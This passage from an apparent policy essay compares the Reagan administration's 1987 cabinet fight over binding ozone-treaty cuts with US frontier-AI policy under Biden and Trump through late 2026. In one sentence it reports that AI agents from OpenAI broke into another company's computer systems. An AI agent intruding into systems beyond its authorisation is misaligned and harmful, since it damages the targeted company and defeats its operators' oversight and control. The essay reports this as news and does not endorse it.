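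Whatever Hodel said, the idea that people could adapt seems to have come up within the administration. In their talking points for 20 May, the economists noted that their figures assumed people would not change their behaviour. They added that such changes could themselves be very costly, since people value being able to go outside "without extensive sun protection".

### Shultz goes over the council's head

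On 29 May Negroponte told Shultz that the council was "not functioning well" and urged him to write to Meese. Shultz wrote to Meese on 1 June that a treaty was within reach "largely on U.S. terms", but that a few agencies were taking positions that would reopen the entire negotiation. He thought industry could make the 20 percent cut with existing products and processes, and that the further 30 percent would require substitutes, which companies would have eight to twelve years to develop.

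Shultz also made it hard for the council to delay. He proposed telling the delegation to continue under its existing authority unless council members had "compelling objections". If they did, he wanted to take the matter to Reagan at once, together with Meese and EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas. The council could no longer weaken the American position just by failing to agree.

Meese answered the next day that he wanted to hear from every cabinet member with an interest in the subject. He assured Shultz that Thomas was now a member of the council and would have his say. The National Security Archive concludes from the letter that Meese was "perhaps not-so-secretly" on Hodel's side. He may have been, but a week later Benedick counted Meese's own Justice Department among the agencies leaning towards the State Department and EPA, and it went on to support the automatic 20 percent cut.

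Shultz also tried to reach the president directly. Benedick's briefing paper includes a short note from Shultz, dated 5 June and headed "Evening Reading", that was apparently meant for Reagan. Shultz warned that the council would meet the following week and that some agencies wanted to weaken the American position, and he described the treaty as a chance for the administration "to score a significant success".

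### The threat of rules for Americans only

Shultz told Meese that the worst outcome for American industry and consumers would be controls that applied only to the United States. A lawsuit gave him reason to think this might happen. In late 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA for failing to regulate CFCs. The Clean Air Act required EPA's administrator to propose controls on any substance that he judged might reasonably be expected to endanger public health by affecting the ozone layer. EPA had called CFC emissions a significant and growing threat in 1980, and the group argued that this statement required the agency to regulate them.

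EPA settled the case by agreeing to a timetable. After an extension, it had to propose regulations, or explain why it would not, by 1 December 1987, and make a final decision by 1 August 1988. State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy (1987) explained in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* that the court had set deadlines but had not told EPA what to decide. A judge would normally defer to the agency's decision unless it was arbitrary. But the record already contained statements that continued CFC use posed a large risk to the ozone layer, so the lawyers expected that a court would reject a decision to do nothing.

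Hodel's side had little to gain by stalling. EPA scientists had produced much of the evidence that would make inaction hard to defend, and an outside expert panel had broadly endorsed their work. Even if the council had dropped the treaty, the legal case for regulating American companies would have remained.

Congress was also pressing the administration for cuts. By 19 May a member had put an article called "Regrettable Retreat on Ozone Front" into the Congressional Record, according to the government's GovInfo index. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling on the administration to negotiate a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Bills in both houses would have imposed cuts of up to 95 percent on the United States alone.

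These pressures made a treaty more attractive to people who disliked regulation, because American companies' foreign competitors would face controls too. The pressures also favoured a strong treaty over a weak one. Benedick warned that the court case could still force EPA to act alone if negotiations did not produce a strong protocol, and a 20 percent cut would have fallen well short of what the Senate had just demanded.

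The administration's earlier diplomacy also made it harder to retreat. American ambassadors and senior officials had spent months urging other governments to accept cuts. West Germany and Japan, which had begun to rethink their positions partly as a result, now asked whether the United States was changing its own. Shultz warned Meese against appearing less concerned about the ozone layer than the European Community and others who had followed the American lead. Harris (1995), in *Ethics, Interests and American Foreign Policy*, argues that the United States sometimes led on ozone and was sometimes pulled along by other countries. In June 1987 it was arguably doing both, because the countries that had followed it gave it a reason not to retreat.

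### The options memo

The council met again on 11 June and then, on 18 June, with Reagan. Thomas and John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, argued for a strong treaty. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he had to decide on the delegation's instructions and that "Right now I don't have the answers." According to Benedick, Whitehead sent the White House chief of staff, Howard Baker, a letter that evening summarising the State Department's position.

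Bledsoe, the Domestic Policy Council's executive secretary, had set out ten issues for Reagan in an options memo. The council was unanimous on five of them. It supported a freeze, strong monitoring, a grace period for developing countries, and a voting system that gave more weight to the main producers and consumers. Even Hodel's department supported the long-term goal of eliminating "realistic threats" to the ozone layer. The main disagreements were about how firmly the treaty should commit its members to cuts. The table lists them alongside the agreed freeze.

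| Issue | Who backed what | Reagan's choice |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | When the US delegation judges that enough producing and consuming countries have ratified: State, EPA, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services. When enough producing countries have ratified under a fixed formula: Interior, Commerce, Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, White House science office | The delegation's judgement |
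| Credit for the 1978 US aerosol ban | Seek it: Interior, Council on Environmental Quality, science office. Do not: State, EPA, Justice, Health and Human Services, Energy, Trade Representative | Do not seek it |
| Freeze at 1986 levels | Seek it: unanimous | Freeze |
| First cut, 20 percent | Automatic unless two-thirds vote to cancel: EPA, State, Justice, Council on Environmental Quality, Health and Human Services, Energy, Trade Representative; also Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113. Only if a majority votes for it: Interior. Schedule no cut: science office | Automatic |
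| Second cut, a further 30 percent | Automatic unless two-thirds vote to cancel: EPA, State. Only if a majority votes for it: Health and Human Services, Justice, Energy, Defense, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative. Schedule no further cut: Commerce, Interior, science office | Automatic |

The choice between an automatic cut and a vote could determine whether the second cut happened. If 40 percent of the members wanted the cut and 60 percent did not, an automatic cut would go ahead because its opponents would fall short of the two-thirds needed to stop it, while a cut that needed a majority would fail. The chairman's draft allowed either arrangement, so the six agencies that wanted a vote could still claim to support the negotiations.

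Thomas wanted automatic cuts because of their effect on industry. Companies could meet a 20 percent target with recycling and other existing methods, but a 50 percent cut would require new chemicals. EPA had convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists to study substitutes. According to draft EPA testimony from May, the panel found that the main obstacle was the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, and that only worldwide regulation could create one. A company might reasonably hesitate to build a factory for a substitute if governments could still choose not to restrict the cheaper product.

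The Defense and Commerce departments wanted to exempt CFC-113 from the first cut because the armed forces had uses for it with no available substitute. Reagan included it anyway. The halons, a related group of fire-extinguishing chemicals, also had defence uses, and the State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* recommended freezing but not cutting them. Reagan took the same position in his instructions.

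According to a note on the options memo, Reagan saw it on 24 June. On every issue, he initialled the option that the State Department and EPA preferred. Interior had agreed with them on a trade clause but lost on the four issues where it opposed them. The approved plan was more modest than the one the State Department had started with. The department's negotiating authority had allowed for scheduled cuts of up to 95 percent, but Reagan approved 50 percent in two stages and left anything further to later scientific reviews.

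Hodel's side won a concession on participation. Hodel had argued that a treaty would achieve little if many producing countries stayed out, and Bledsoe had warned Reagan that production in those countries could eventually offset everyone else's cuts. This free-rider problem was a serious objection, even if Hodel also found it useful for slowing the talks. Benedick suspected Interior and the science office of raising such points to prevent an agreement. In the formal instructions that the White House (1987) issued on 25 June, Reagan told the delegation that he expected ratification by "well above a majority" of the major producing and consuming countries before the treaty took effect. That requirement went beyond the option Reagan had initialled.

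The White House did not publicise the decision, and staff advised Baker to insist on confidentiality when he spoke to Whitehead. Benedick thought the secrecy spared Hodel's side further embarrassment. It also meant that few people outside the government knew how narrow the support for an automatic second cut had been.

### Why Reagan chose the stronger treaty

Nobody has found a document in which Reagan gives his reasons. The National Security Archive calls the six days between his diary entry and his initials "something of a mystery". Benedick credited Shultz's "personal and behind-the-scenes interventions" with preventing a dramatic reversal of American policy. The papers show that Shultz and his staff worked hard on the issue, from the letter to Meese on 1 June to Whitehead's letter to Baker on the 18th. Shultz had a good deal of influence with Reagan, who ended up agreeing with him on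 every point. But Benedick worked for Shultz and prepared several of these papers, so he is not an independent witness to how much they mattered.

The National Security Archive thinks the economists' analysis "must have also played a major role". It weakened the claim that controls would cost too much, and because it came from Reagan's own economic advisers, it was hard to dismiss as EPA advocacy. But it did not settle the argument. The council's meeting failed five days after the economists wrote up their figures, and as late as 9 June Benedick still listed the economists as possible doubters about an automatic second cut. Their analysis supported a further 30 percent reduction, but it was less relevant to whether that reduction should be automatic or depend on a vote, the point that separated the State Department and EPA from six other agencies.

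Reagan was also politically weak that month. Congress was holding daily hearings on Iran-Contra, the scandal over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran and its diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Overruling the State Department would have meant another fight with Congress, where the Senate had just voted 80 to 2 on the subject. Militello also cites the approaching 1988 election and the support of American business. These are plausible reasons to avoid a public retreat, but they don't fully explain why Reagan didn't choose an automatic 20 percent cut with a vote on the rest. That option would have had more support in the cabinet, and he could have defended it as a compromise.

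The best-known explanation is that Reagan had had skin cancer. Doctors removed a cancerous growth from his nose in 1985, a few months after British scientists reported the ozone hole. Waxman reports that Shultz told documentary makers decades later that the cancer and Reagan's love of riding outdoors may have helped him see how it all related to the ozone hole. Shultz was a friend guessing at Reagan's thinking, and Reagan's diary counts against the idea that his illness had already convinced him, since nearly two years after the operation he still didn't know what to do. Thomas remembered Reagan as supportive, especially once it became clear that business was on board and that substitutes would have a market.

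In making the official case, EPA relied less on the ozone hole than on projections of what continued CFC use would do to the ozone layer worldwide. In draft testimony for the Senate in May 1987, Thomas explained that EPA's risk assessment and the decisions made so far assumed that scientists did not yet know enough about the hole's cause or its implications for the rest of the world. The hole may still have influenced Reagan and the public, who did not have to follow EPA's method.

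The evidence is better on how the choice reached Reagan than on why he made it. The lawsuit and Congress gave every agency a reason to accept some controls, and by June all of them supported a freeze. Most of the cabinet declined to support the automatic second cut, but Shultz and Thomas kept it among the options. Reagan picked it, probably for some mixture of the reasons above, although following most of his advisers would have meant asking for a weaker treaty.

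### Did the treaty export American rules?

Militello sees the dispute as a contest between two kinds of nationalism. Supporters of the first, which he traces to the New Deal, wanted to protect Americans from the side effects of capitalism and spread American regulations abroad. The second was Reagan's own neo-conservative nationalism, whose supporters wanted less regulation at home and distrusted treaties that might limit American sovereignty. He considers the Montreal Protocol the last success of the regulatory side. It imposed the United States' existing level of environmental protection on the rest of the world, so that American companies would not suffer for having adapted first.

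This helps explain how a government hostile to regulation could lead the negotiation of such a treaty. When the State Department requested authority to negotiate, it cited protection from one-sided rules as a reason, and industry had the same interest. The American law also allowed EPA to act before the science was certain, while Militello points out that European governments needed firmer proof before they could ban a substance. A treaty that required action despite uncertainty would bring them closer to the American approach.

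The administration wanted other countries to share in rules that American companies were likely to face anyway. It was not simply exporting American rules, because most of them did not exist yet. The 1978 American ban covered only non-essential aerosols. The treaty would also restrict the CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents, where American companies still had most of the work to do.

The cabinet also did not divide neatly into two camps. Six agencies took a middle position on the second cut, and Hodel was the official who most wanted other countries to copy the existing American ban on aerosols. His department had asked that Europe and Japan match the ban first, and then that the United States receive credit for it. Reagan turned down the request for credit because the State Department was convinced it would halt the negotiations. Militello also relies heavily on Benedick's history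 of the talks, and Benedick had strong reason to present the episode as a clear victory over the opponents of regulation.

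## What the United States has sought from AI since 2023

Reagan told his negotiators to seek a treaty with automatic cuts. No president has asked other governments for comparable binding limits on frontier AI, though Joe Biden and Donald Trump differed a good deal over rules at home. Biden wanted companies to test their most capable models and report the results while the United States stayed ahead. Trump has made staying ahead the main aim, and his officials have opposed new international bodies that might write rules.

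### Testing and leadership under Biden

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, imposed the first federal duties aimed at frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training very large models had to report the training to the government, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of their safety tests.

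The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could revise. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. The order also gave officials no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly in its tests. It was like requiring chemical companies to report their output before anyone had decided whether to freeze it. Such reports don't limit production by themselves, but regulators need them to freeze it at a given year's level, as the ozone negotiators did with 1986.

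Biden's order directed the State Department to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. Biden had brokered the companies' commitments in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He issued the order two days before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

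The Biden administration signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national security or limit the capabilities of AI models. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a nonbinding American resolution on safe AI.

The national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 linked safety more explicitly to American leadership in AI. Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Agencies were to bring in foreign researchers, make it easier to build data centres and protect American developers from spies. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main government contact for AI companies on testing. Within 180 days, the institute was to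 seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

Biden's officials saw little conflict between these aims. They expected government agencies to adopt AI faster if they could trust it, and allies to prefer technology from a country that tested its products. They may well be right about modest precautions. But the memorandum did not say what the government should do if a model failed a test while a Chinese competitor was close behind, when the two aims would conflict.

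### Dominance becomes the stated aim

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with that policy.

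Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international summit in Paris that February. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that established companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from smaller competitors. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, treats the speech as an early version of the case the administration made to the G20 in September 2026.

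The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. Its opening, reproduced on Chiang's personal website, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" global technological dominance as a matter of national security. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan also treats winning the race as an economic imperative. The United States would pursue that goal by removing regulations, building data centres and power plants, and selling American chips, models and software to allies as a package. American diplomats were to resist burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international bodies.

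The plan was less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. It called for research into how models reach their answers and how to control the models, and for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. It also kept a role for government tests of frontier models, which the administration assigned to the institute set up under Biden, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration evidently thought it could test for some dangers without giving other governments a say.

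In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Kratsios heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which in 1987 opposed scheduling any cuts in CFCs.

The day before, however, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. The convention is a binding treaty, so the administration does not object to every international limit. But the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and would lose little from stricter enforcement, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrain it in a field where it leads.

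At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation offered other countries "real AI sovereignty" in place of global governance. The phrase, used in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), meant roughly that a country should have advanced AI of its own to use, and that American companies would supply it. Kratsios led the delegation, which included under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments. In 1986 the State Department had sought authority to negotiate limits on an American industry's product, but in Delhi one of its senior officials helped to promote American AI.

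### What changed and what continued

The table sets the two policies side by side.

| | Biden, 2023–2024 | Trump, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Lead in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Sustain and enhance global dominance |
| Federal duties on frontier developers | Mandatory reports on the largest training runs; voluntary safety pledges | No mandatory reports under the Biden order; voluntary review and a voluntary accord |
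| State AI laws | No campaign against them | Lawsuits, funding conditions and a request that Congress override them |
| International rules | Voluntary commitments, a UN resolution and a human rights convention | Opposition to new governing bodies |
| Advanced chips for China | Restricted | Restricted, with some exceptions |

The largest change at home was the loss of the mandatory reports, though Biden's Commerce Department had not finished its proposed rule for quarterly reports when Trump took office. Abroad, the United States went from weakly supporting international rules to actively opposing them. This matters because a government that supports voluntary standards can later ask for stronger ones, as the American delegation did on ozone after a framework convention that required no cuts.

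Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI capability and restricted chip exports to China to protect that lead. Both preferred that companies test their own models and share the results with officials. Biden might have sought binding limits in a second term, but neither his executive order nor his memorandum committed the United States to seeking them.

### A voluntary system in 2026

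The administration began to take more interest in frontier risks in the spring of 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order for a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the models' growing ability to attack computer systems. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still boasted of having eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

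Outsiders could not easily judge the new system because the White House kept its framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Confidentiality may protect trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities, but it makes the review a poor model for other governments, which cannot copy a procedure they have not seen.

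By then AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace or more oversight. Trump's replies varied from day to day. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that on 13 September he warned against a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that he wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

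In the same post, Trump claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The administration was therefore willing to restrain a developer when it chose, but it had no published rule that other developers could use to predict its actions or that it could ask other countries to match.

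On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

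- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The external audit is potentially the most useful layer, since companies now do most of the testing of their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Auditors could therefore apply different standards, and a company can presumably choose which one to hire. The accord also does not say that a model that fails its audit must stay off the market.

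The accord's signatories disagreed about what they had signed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The text partly supports Amodei, because it says that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should come out in February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force began by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility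 will not be tolerated".

The main purpose of the Super Intelligence Force is to coordinate the government so that the United States keeps leading the world in AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups that the force will consult, which include consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies but not foreign governments. The other named leaders do not include anyone from the State Department. Crowell & Moring name three, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

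The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". This is a sensible job for prosecutors, but it treats the misuse of American technology as a much greater danger than the race to build it.

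That month the Democrats won the midterm elections, and Trump told CBS that he would work with them on safeguards. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Duster had reported much the same view two months earlier, though commentators took the interview as a softening, and it was certainly milder than talk of a sick conspiracy. Trump's condition that the United States must not fall behind has hardly changed, though his tone often has.

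On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These are real steps for an accord only nine weeks old, but no law requires the companies to meet the deadlines.

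### Asking the G20 to build nothing

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. That gives it an unusually good opportunity to propose international rules, since the host largely sets the agenda. On 1 September, a White House official said the United States would instead ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI.

Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the two-day meeting in North Carolina. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk by video. Stan points out that the administration wanted to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, rather than propose alternative rules of its own. Canada indicated that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

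The G20 cannot compel its members, so a pledge against international oversight of AI would not stop any of them from regulating AI at home. Stan argues that the G20's language still matters because governments cite it when they decide what they are entitled to do. Such a pledge would give cautious governments an excuse not to act and make it slightly harder to start negotiating any later treaty.

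In October the administration also pressed the International Monetary Fund to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in a statement by its governing committee, which puzzled several members, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026). The same report, citing Bloomberg, says that Washington did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the G20 leaders' summit, which they traditionally attend.

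That summit is due to take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Ahead of the summit, the United States is organising meetings on AI, drafting language and pressing other members, in an effort to keep an international regime from forming. This differs from the passivity that Kindleberger saw in the 1930s.

### The case for putting the lead first

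Trump's own argument is about China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." He said this would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage". If the leading country slows down alone, its rival catches up and builds the dangerous systems anyway, and the country that cared more about the danger has less say in how people use them.

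This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that would bind both countries. In 1987 Hodel similarly warned that producers outside an ozone agreement could cancel out everyone else's cuts, and Reagan responded by telling his delegation to insist on wide participation before the treaty took effect. If China really had no guardrails, that would be a reason to want some that applied to China. A defender of Trump's policy could reply that China might sign and then cheat, since a training run is easier to hide than a chemical plant. That is a serious worry, but it is a reason to study verification before ruling out an agreement.

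The premise is also inaccurate. Chinese companies work under state supervision, and since 2023 providers of public generative AI services have had to meet binding rules. Many of those rules are meant to control political content, and they don't show that Chinese developers are careful about catastrophic risks.

Defenders argue more persuasively that a lead provides a safety margin. If American companies reach a dangerous capability first, they can warn people and repair weaknesses before anyone else can exploit them. Something like this seems to have happened with cryptography in early December 2026, when recent advances led the American government and eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to urge a rapid move to stronger encryption. The White House said that the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi, a critic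 of the race, nevertheless writes that some future capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead.

How much safety a lead provides depends on what the leader does with it. A year's advantage helps only if somebody uses the time to fix weaknesses, and perhaps holds back the next model while they do. A company that uses the whole year to build something more capable will have new weaknesses to fix and no more time than before. The argument therefore supports both keeping a lead and being willing to give up some of it. Trump's officials have said a lot about keeping a lead but little about giving any of it up.

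The Action Plan and the Delhi delegation also made an economic and diplomatic case. Countries that run their hospitals and ministries on American models and chips will depend on American suppliers and will probably adopt American technical standards. This resembles Krasner's account of how Britain and the United States used the attraction of their markets to draw others into open trade. Such dependence could give Washington considerable influence over a future agreement. For now, the administration wants to use this influence to sell more technology and to keep China from selling its own.

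Another argument is that American diplomats should wait until Congress has settled the rules for AI at home. On this view, a leader without working domestic rules has little to offer abroad, because it cannot show other governments that its rules are affordable or that they work. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, and the states are each writing their own. Trump has called for one federal standard since at least November 2025, when he warned that a patchwork of 50 regimes would let China "easily catch" up, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025).

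The ozone case partly supports this. The aerosol ban and the Clean Air Act gave the American delegation some authority when it asked other countries to act. But the United States negotiated the treaty before it had regulated most other uses of CFCs, and used the treaty to make the domestic rules easier for its industry to accept.

It is also unclear whether the standard Trump wants would give diplomats much to offer. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry on the administration's legislative proposal, the framework would override state laws and create no new regulatory bodies. That might help innovation, but a negotiator could not present it as a working example of how to control a dangerous model, which the argument about order requires. That argument therefore counts against the present policy unless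 Congress adds substantive rules.

### Disagreements in Washington, then and now

The best-known dispute in Trump's cabinet is about selling advanced chips to China, whereas Reagan's cabinet argued in 1987 about how firmly an ozone treaty should bind all countries, including the United States. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative had advised Trump against letting Nvidia sell its newest chips to China. That month Bessent publicly suggested that such sales might be acceptable in a year or two, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. In December Trump allowed sales of a somewhat older model.

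The Treasury and Commerce departments seem to have disagreed more about timing than about principle. One side wanted to keep Chinese developers short of compute, while the other saw advantages in selling them slightly less advanced chips. Both were discussing how to stay ahead, and nobody in the reported dispute proposed that the United States accept a limit too.

Congress and the states have pushed harder for rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The margin was larger than in 1987, when senators voted 80 to 2 to tell the administration to negotiate a treaty with automatic CFC cuts of at least half. In 2025 senators were instead telling the administration not to interfere with state regulation of AI.

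Several states have used that freedom. Crowell & Moring describe new state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation of frontier models. Its prospects may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers, according to the Bulgarian Vesti.bg report *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*.

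Trump has tried other ways to stop states from regulating AI. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and tie some broadband funding to a state's regulatory record. It asked for draft legislation to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the policy depends on the courts or Congress.

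The comparison with 1987 is particularly close here because American companies faced domestic rules both times that their foreign competitors might escape. The State Department used a treaty to extend the CFC rules to those competitors, while Trump is responding on AI by removing the rules from American companies. Both approaches protect industry from a disadvantage, but only the treaty sets international limits.

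The two administrations had different options. In 1987 the Clean Air Act made it legally risky for EPA to do nothing about CFCs, and plaintiffs had sued for limits on the industry. No federal statute imposes a similar duty to regulate frontier AI, so no advocacy group can sue to enforce one. Some plaintiffs have instead brought antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

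The other big CFC-producing countries were mostly allies such as West Germany and Japan, whose governments American ambassadors could hope to persuade, whereas the AI competitor that matters most to Trump is China. Current state AI laws mainly require disclosure, incident reports and audits. Complying with them costs a frontier developer far less than halving its output would, so the companies have less reason to insist that foreign competitors carry the same burden.

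### Is there a counterpart to Shultz?

The clearest calls for binding international limits come from outside the government. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues had proposed their international monopoly on advanced AI two years earlier. Some company leaders have also moved in this direction, at least on coordination. "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination," Altman wrote in a September 2026 post quoted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026). Coordination could mean much less than a treaty, and Altman's position is closer to that of the CFC makers who came to support a global limit in 1986 than to Shultz's.

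Shultz had Reagan's trust, and his department already had a mandate to negotiate. He could therefore present the treaty as existing policy and make his opponents explain why they wanted to change it.

Nobody in Trump's administration has publicly taken up this role for AI. Rubio holds Shultz's old office, but his known intervention concerned chip sales to China. Kratsios handles the international side and has used that position to reject global governance. Vance has said that the United States should regulate wisely while staying ahead, which falls well short of asking other countries to share a limit. Clayton comes closest in one respect, because his force will give the president a report on the risks. But his instructions are to preserve American leadership, and no negotiation is under way for him to defend.

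The public record of what the United States has sought from AI could be misleading, because officials may be disagreeing in memos that have not been released. Newspapers learned of the 1987 quarrel over ozone only in its last weeks, and historians waited much longer for the memos that show who wanted what. A reader of the American press in early 1987 would not have guessed that Shultz would go over the council's head in June.

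Even so, there were more visible signs of a possible agreement in early 1987 than there are today. American negotiators were already discussing cuts with other governments, and the argument at home was about whether to restrain the negotiators. An official who wanted binding limits on AI would first have to persuade Trump to open negotiations, despite the positions he and his advisers have taken publicly since Paris. Trump does change his mind, and his November remarks suggest that he would listen to a plan that kept the United States ahead of China. The Force's report in February is the next obvious chance to present one to him.

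## What binding limits are worth to the United States

American officials estimated in dollars the costs and savings to the country from limiting CFCs. In the provision model, a state supplies a public good when its own gain exceeds the cost, so these estimates are good evidence of how strong the American interest in an ozone treaty was. The same comparison can be attempted for limits on AI, but the costs and benefits are much harder to estimate.

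### A hundred to one

On 15 May 1987, Thomas Moore, one of the three members of the Council of Economic Advisers, asked the White House to add a paragraph on costs and benefits to the paper it was preparing for the cabinet. His one-page request is titled *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987).

Moore started from EPA's projections of how many more people would die of skin cancer as the ozone layer thinned. He counted only Americans alive in 1987 or born by 2075. He gave each avoided death a standard dollar value, discounted future deaths, and compared the total with what industry and EPA expected the controls to cost.

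| | Freeze plus 20 percent cut | Further 30 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| US skin cancer deaths avoided | 992,900 | 78,700 |
| Benefit in 1987 dollars | About $1.3 trillion | $106 billion |
| Cost | At most $13 billion | No separate total |
| Benefits relative to costs | About 100 to 1 | Much lower, but still favourable |

The freeze and the 20 percent cut accounted for about 93 percent of the deaths avoided, because most of the danger came from growth in CFC and halon use. In the baseline of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), that use keeps rising until 2050, and the stratosphere loses at least half its ozone by the end of the 21st century. EPA expected its mildest international option, a freeze on CFCs, to limit the loss to about 8 percent, and its strictest to limit it to about 1 percent.

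By Moore's figures, the second cut that divided the cabinet mattered much less than the freeze that everyone accepted. It was still worthwhile, because its $106 billion benefit was eight times the highest cost he gave for the freeze and the 20 percent cut together.

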